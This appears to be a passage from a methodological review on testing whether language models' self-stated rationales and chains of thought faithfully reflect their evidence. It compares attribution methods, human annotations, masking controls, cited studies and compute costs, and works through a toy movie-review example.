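| Dataset consistency (higher is better) | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.047 |
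| Average of the five properties | 0.809 | 0.796 | 0.201 |

LIME has a higher average score than input×gradient, but masking its top words reduced the model's performance less, and its rankings agreed less with human annotations. Its average is higher because it scored better on confidence and rationale consistency. Atanasova and colleagues expected it to do well on confidence because it computes its scores from changes in confidence. A developer who wants to know which words drove an answer should prefer input×gradient here, despite LIME's higher average.

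On movie reviews, gradient saliency had the best average across the properties for BERT, 0.687 against 0.517 for random scores. But its area under the masking curve was 49.1, about the same as the 49.3 for random scores. The top-ranked method was therefore no better than chance at finding the words BERT's predictions depended on, and its high average came from the other properties.

### Single words, word pairs and phrases

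*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three forms of explanation for tasks that involve two texts, such as a claim and its evidence: lists of single words, lists of word pairs (one word from each text) and lists of phrase pairs. In an example from Sun's thesis, a phrase pair links "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other, which a list of single words can't do.

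The framework covers removal tests, agreement with annotators, simulatability and complexity. For simulatability, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, with and without the explanation marked in the text. Complexity is the entropy of the scores, −Σ p ln p, where p is each score's share of the total. It is low when a few scores make up most of the total. The toy review's leave-one-out scores of 30 and 20 have an entropy of 0.67, while equal scores for all eight words would give 2.08.

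Sun and colleagues tested 12 cases, covering every combination of two datasets (SNLI and FEVER), two small transformers (BERT and BART) and three attribution techniques. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven cases, and phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven. Phrase pairs also had the best simulatability in nine, improving the second model's predictions by up to 7.9 F1 points. Three equally good forms would each be best in about four cases, so seven is a modest lead.

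Phrase pairs also agreed better with annotators than single words did, and Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between such agreement and comprehensiveness. A phrase includes words that make it readable but don't affect the prediction. However, the phrase pairs' advantage in human agreement seems partly due to their format. For BERT on FEVER, phrase pairs chosen at random scored 67.5, while the three single-word methods scored between 56.9 and 61.1. The researchers also built the single-word reference for FEVER from pairs that annotators had marked, which may favor explanations made of pairs.

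The thesis reports a similar tension in free-text explanations. Sun and co-workers used phrase pairs to guide explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. One version followed the phrases closely and scored higher on faithfulness, but people rated a looser version as more helpful. A single quality score would have favored one version without showing where each was weaker.

### Sorting inputs by where people and attribution differ

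Separate scores are also useful for individual inputs. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) compared attribution with human annotations on images and text. For each input, they computed the precision and recall of the attributed features against the human-annotated ones, and the intersection of the two sets divided by their union.

These scores separate four situations: attribution highlights nearly the same words that people marked, only some of them, those words and others, or almost none of them. Each can occur with a right or a wrong answer, which gives eight patterns. In one beer review, a model correctly predicted the aroma rating with almost no overlap, relying on "zilch", which came from a remark about taste. This suggests the model had learned that ratings for different qualities tend to go together.

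A dermatologist used the tool to examine a model that classified skin lesions. In some images, the model had relied on artifacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign cases. After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." In other images, the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it, which the dermatologist found interesting because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. The model used features outside the human annotation in both groups of images, but the dermatologist objected only to its use of the artifacts.

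In a second case study, a researcher had already analyzed a set of beer reviews by hand but had not noticed incomplete or incorrect annotations until looking at the low-overlap cases. These case studies were short sessions with single users, so they show what such sorting can reveal but not how often it does so. Boggust and colleagues also leave open whether the attribution methods are faithful. Testing a self-explanation adds a third list of words, the model's own, so the lists can disagree in more ways.

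### A procedure for testing self-explanations

The table shows one way to combine the references. Published findings support the individual steps, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. The last column lists the parts based on reasoning alone.

| Step | Published finding | Untested reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the rationale claims | Shanklin and colleagues proved that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two rationales in opposite orders | Ask for necessary or sufficient words, and judge the answer by the matching test |
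| 2. Fix the number of words | Fayyaz and colleagues found that a stated word count changed agreement with annotators | Set the count in advance and ask for words in order of importance |
| 3. Mask random words, annotators' words and everything | Carton and colleagues found that a model's answer to a blank input distorts removal scores | Stop if masking everything rarely changes the answer |
| 4. Use two attribution methods with different assumptions | Neely and colleagues found that methods often disagree | Treat words that both methods rank highly as the firm part of the reference |
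| 5. Compare with human rationales | Boggust and colleagues used mismatches to find flawed models and flawed annotations | Use the match to measure plausibility only, and the mismatches to choose inputs for closer study |
| 6. Plant cues where possible | Bastings and colleagues found that a method can detect one planted shortcut and miss another | Give these inputs more weight than ordinary ones |
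| 7. Report each result with its uncertainty | The averages in Atanasova and colleagues' study hid failures on single properties | Measure variation between inputs, runs and prompts separately |

The word count should come from the length of the text or from the annotations. If it came from the model's own list, a model could improve its comprehensiveness just by naming more words. Models may also list words in reading order, which makes it risky to cut a long list down afterward, so the prompt should ask for a ranking. A fixed count also allows one set of random draws to serve as the baseline for every list.

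Of the three controls in step 3, masking everything reveals label collapse, masking random words gives the baseline, and masking the annotators' words shows whether the model depends on the evidence people use. If masking those words has no more effect than masking random ones, an explanation that names them is plausible but probably unfaithful.

For step 4, one method could use gradients and the other could remove words. Both should rank only the words of the text being classified, so that instruction words can't fill the top places. Words that only one method ranks highly remain undecided, and the evaluation should report how many there are.

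The report should also include each model's accuracy, because a comparison made at one level of accuracy may come out differently at another. Fayyaz and colleagues found that input×gradient agreed more with annotators as accuracy rose over ten epochs of fine-tuning on FEVER. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.70 to 0.97 for three models. For the words that models picked when prompted, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.86.

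With 300 inputs, a flip rate of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 46% from the choice of inputs alone. Results also vary between runs of the same prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating sensitivity to prompt wording as a separate source of variation, which means running several versions of the prompt and reporting the spread. They also warn that altered inputs can cause refusals. Counting a refusal as a changed label would inflate the flip rate.

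### Reading the patterns

Here, a stated rationale "matches" a reference if it agrees with that reference clearly better than random words do over a set of inputs. For each combination of matches and mismatches, the table lists rival explanations and a check that could distinguish between them.

| The stated words match | Rival explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| People but not attribution | The model gave a conventional reason that it didn't use. Or it used several redundant words, and attribution gave each of them little credit. Or the attribution method failed. | Remove the disputed words alone and together with others. Try a method with different assumptions. |
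| Attribution but not people | The model used a shortcut and reported it. Or it used good evidence that the annotators skipped. | Ask annotators whether the words support the label. Test inputs where the words point to the wrong label. |
| Both | The model used ordinary evidence and reported it. Or it wrote the usual reason, which happened to be the right one. | Plant a cue, or choose inputs where people and attribution differ. |
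| Neither | The model misreported its evidence. Or its list was too short or contained unusable words. Or its answer didn't depend on the text. | Mask everything, count the usable words, and compare the stated words with random ones in a removal test. |

The evaluation needs separate tables for the model's correct and incorrect answers, because annotators usually justify the correct label. A model that makes a mistake and accurately explains how it reached its answer will therefore tend to fall in the second row.

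When the conventional reason for an answer is also the model's real reason, a match with both references is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The second row can be more informative if removing the odd word that the model named also changes the answer.

Redundant words can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful in any row. Carton and colleagues propose checking for this with a fidelity curve, which plots the removal scores as the experimenter hides a growing share of the rationale's words at random. If the scores barely change until most of the words are gone, the words duplicate one another. They found more redundancy in their three classification tasks than in their three tasks that compare a document with a question or claim. A small effect from removing one word is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness for a movie review than for a fact-check.

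### The toy review, step by step

For "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the model named "acting" and "superb". The attribution reference, based on leave-one-out scores, is "superb" and "but". The next table compares these two pairs with the average over all 28 possible pairs of words. The last two rows are in percentage points.

| Measure | acting, superb | superb, but | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
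| F1 with annotators | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F1 with attribution | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 30 | 50 | 11.8 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 26.8 |

Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.75 for both lists, which hides the difference between a conventional explanation and one closer to the formula. Normalizing can also hide it. Masking the whole review lowers the score from 80 to 50. Dividing comprehensiveness by that 30-point drop gives 1 for the stated words and 1.67 for {superb, but}, but Carton and colleagues' version caps the result at 1, so the two lists would tie. The raw scores therefore have to appear beside the normalized ones.

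The stated words did much better than the average random pair on comprehensiveness. However, seven of the 28 pairs scored 30 or more, and those seven are exactly the pairs that contain "superb". The result therefore supports the claim about "superb" but not the one about "acting". The annotators marked the same words as the explanation, so their choices can't help separate the two claims here.

The pattern is closest to the first row, a match with people but not with attribution. Since nearly half of all word pairs would match attribution at least as well, one review isn't enough to establish even a partial match. If the same pattern held over hundreds of reviews, it would be worth investigating.

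Suppose the investigator suspects that attribution missed "acting" because another word duplicates it. Removing "acting" alone doesn't change the score. Removing it with "superb" lowers the score by 30 points, and removing it with "but" lowers it by 20, the same as removing "superb" or "but" alone. Removing "acting" with each of the remaining words shows no hidden contribution either, so the conventional reason is the best explanation. In a real model, three or more words might duplicate one another, and a test of pairs would miss that.

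Removing "but" to give "The plot drags. The acting is superb." shows what the explanation left out. The edit keeps the words that annotators marked, and they would probably mark them again. However, the toy score falls from 80 to 60 because "but" no longer cancels "drags". Someone relying on the stated explanation would have had no reason to expect a fall.

### When only an API is available

Many people can use a model only through an API that accepts and returns text. They can't obtain gradients or attention weights, and some services don't provide probabilities. For this reason, Fayyaz and colleagues could test only prompted rationales for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they also computed attributions for the open models.

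Random words, annotators' words and full masking still work, because they need only new inputs. Without probabilities, the experimenter can report flip rates or run each input many times and count the answers. Counts from repeated runs are imprecise. If a model answers "positive" in 80% of 50 runs before a removal and 50% of 50 runs after it, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, which is small enough to detect this 30-point fall but not a 10-point one. Repeated runs also help only if the model's output varies, since a model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer whether that answer's probability is 51% or 99%.

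Step 4 is weakened most when the model is available only through an API, because the attribution methods that still work all remove words and so are less independent of each other. Replacing the removed words differently in each method, such as with a mask in one and a neutral word in the other, restores some of that independence. Attributions computed on an open model can't be used instead, because they explain that model's answers and not those of the model being evaluated.

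Tests with inserted words and planted hints matter more when attribution is weak. Sun notes that researchers have adapted the inserted-word test to closed models that don't reveal answer probabilities. Evaluators usually can't plant shortcuts during training, because that requires control over the training data.

### When the explanation is long reasoning

A chain of thought may run to hundreds of words, many of which don't come from the input, so a short word list can't represent it. The natural unit is a sentence or a reasoning step. *Contextual* tests alter the text, for example by deleting or corrupting a step, and check the answer, but the model's weights may still encode the information in that step. *Parametric* tests address this by changing the weights so that the model unlearns the information, then checking whether its answer changes.

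*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* compared the two kinds of faithfulness on three models and two question-answering datasets. The researchers sampled several chains of thought per question, used one metric to pick the most and least faithful, trained the model to prefer the most faithful, and scored it on six metrics. Training toward parametric faithfulness improved results fairly consistently on both kinds of test, while training toward a contextual metric improved them unevenly. They conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target.

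A parametric test is not a gold standard, because Sun cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. It therefore needs its own version of the random-word control, in which the model unlearns a step that has nothing to do with the answer. An evaluation should include at least one test of each kind and report the results separately.

Human judgments are a poor guide to these differences. On manual inspection, contextual training usually made the reasoning more consistent with the answer, whereas parametric training changed the visible text less and sometimes added relevant facts. People can check whether a step is correct or follows from the previous one, but that measures the quality of the argument rather than its faithfulness. Hint tests also need care, because a chain of thought may omit an influential hint when the model's reasoning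 budget is limited. Repeating the test with a larger budget would help show whether the limit caused the omission.

### What the checks cost

The choice of attribution method has the largest effect on the amount of computation needed, and the differences between methods grow with the length of the text. The table uses Atanasova and colleagues' measurements for BERT, scaled so that gradient saliency equals 1.

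| Method | e-SNLI | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 4 | 750 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 120 |
| Shapley sampling | 330 | 4,500 |

Shapley methods were also the main reason Sun and colleagues drew samples of 4,000 examples and used only small models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the computation required by traditional attribution methods limits their use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

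Of the other steps, the random baseline needs the most runs. Suppose an evaluation covers four word lists: the model's, the annotators' and two from attribution. Each input needs one run on the full text, one on a blank text, and two for each list, one with the listed words removed and one with only those words kept. Testing 50 random word sets the same way adds 100 runs. Leave-one-out on a 20-word text adds 20, for a total of 130 runs per input, or 39,000 for 300 inputs. If an API provides no probabilities and the experimenter repeats every run 50 times, the total is nearly two million.

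Most of this computation is avoidable. Fifty random sets are useful for judging a single input, but five per input are enough for a stable average because they still provide 1,500 sets across the evaluation. Using five cuts the total to 12,000 runs. Full masking should come first, because it takes only one extra run per input and may show that the other removal tests aren't worth running.
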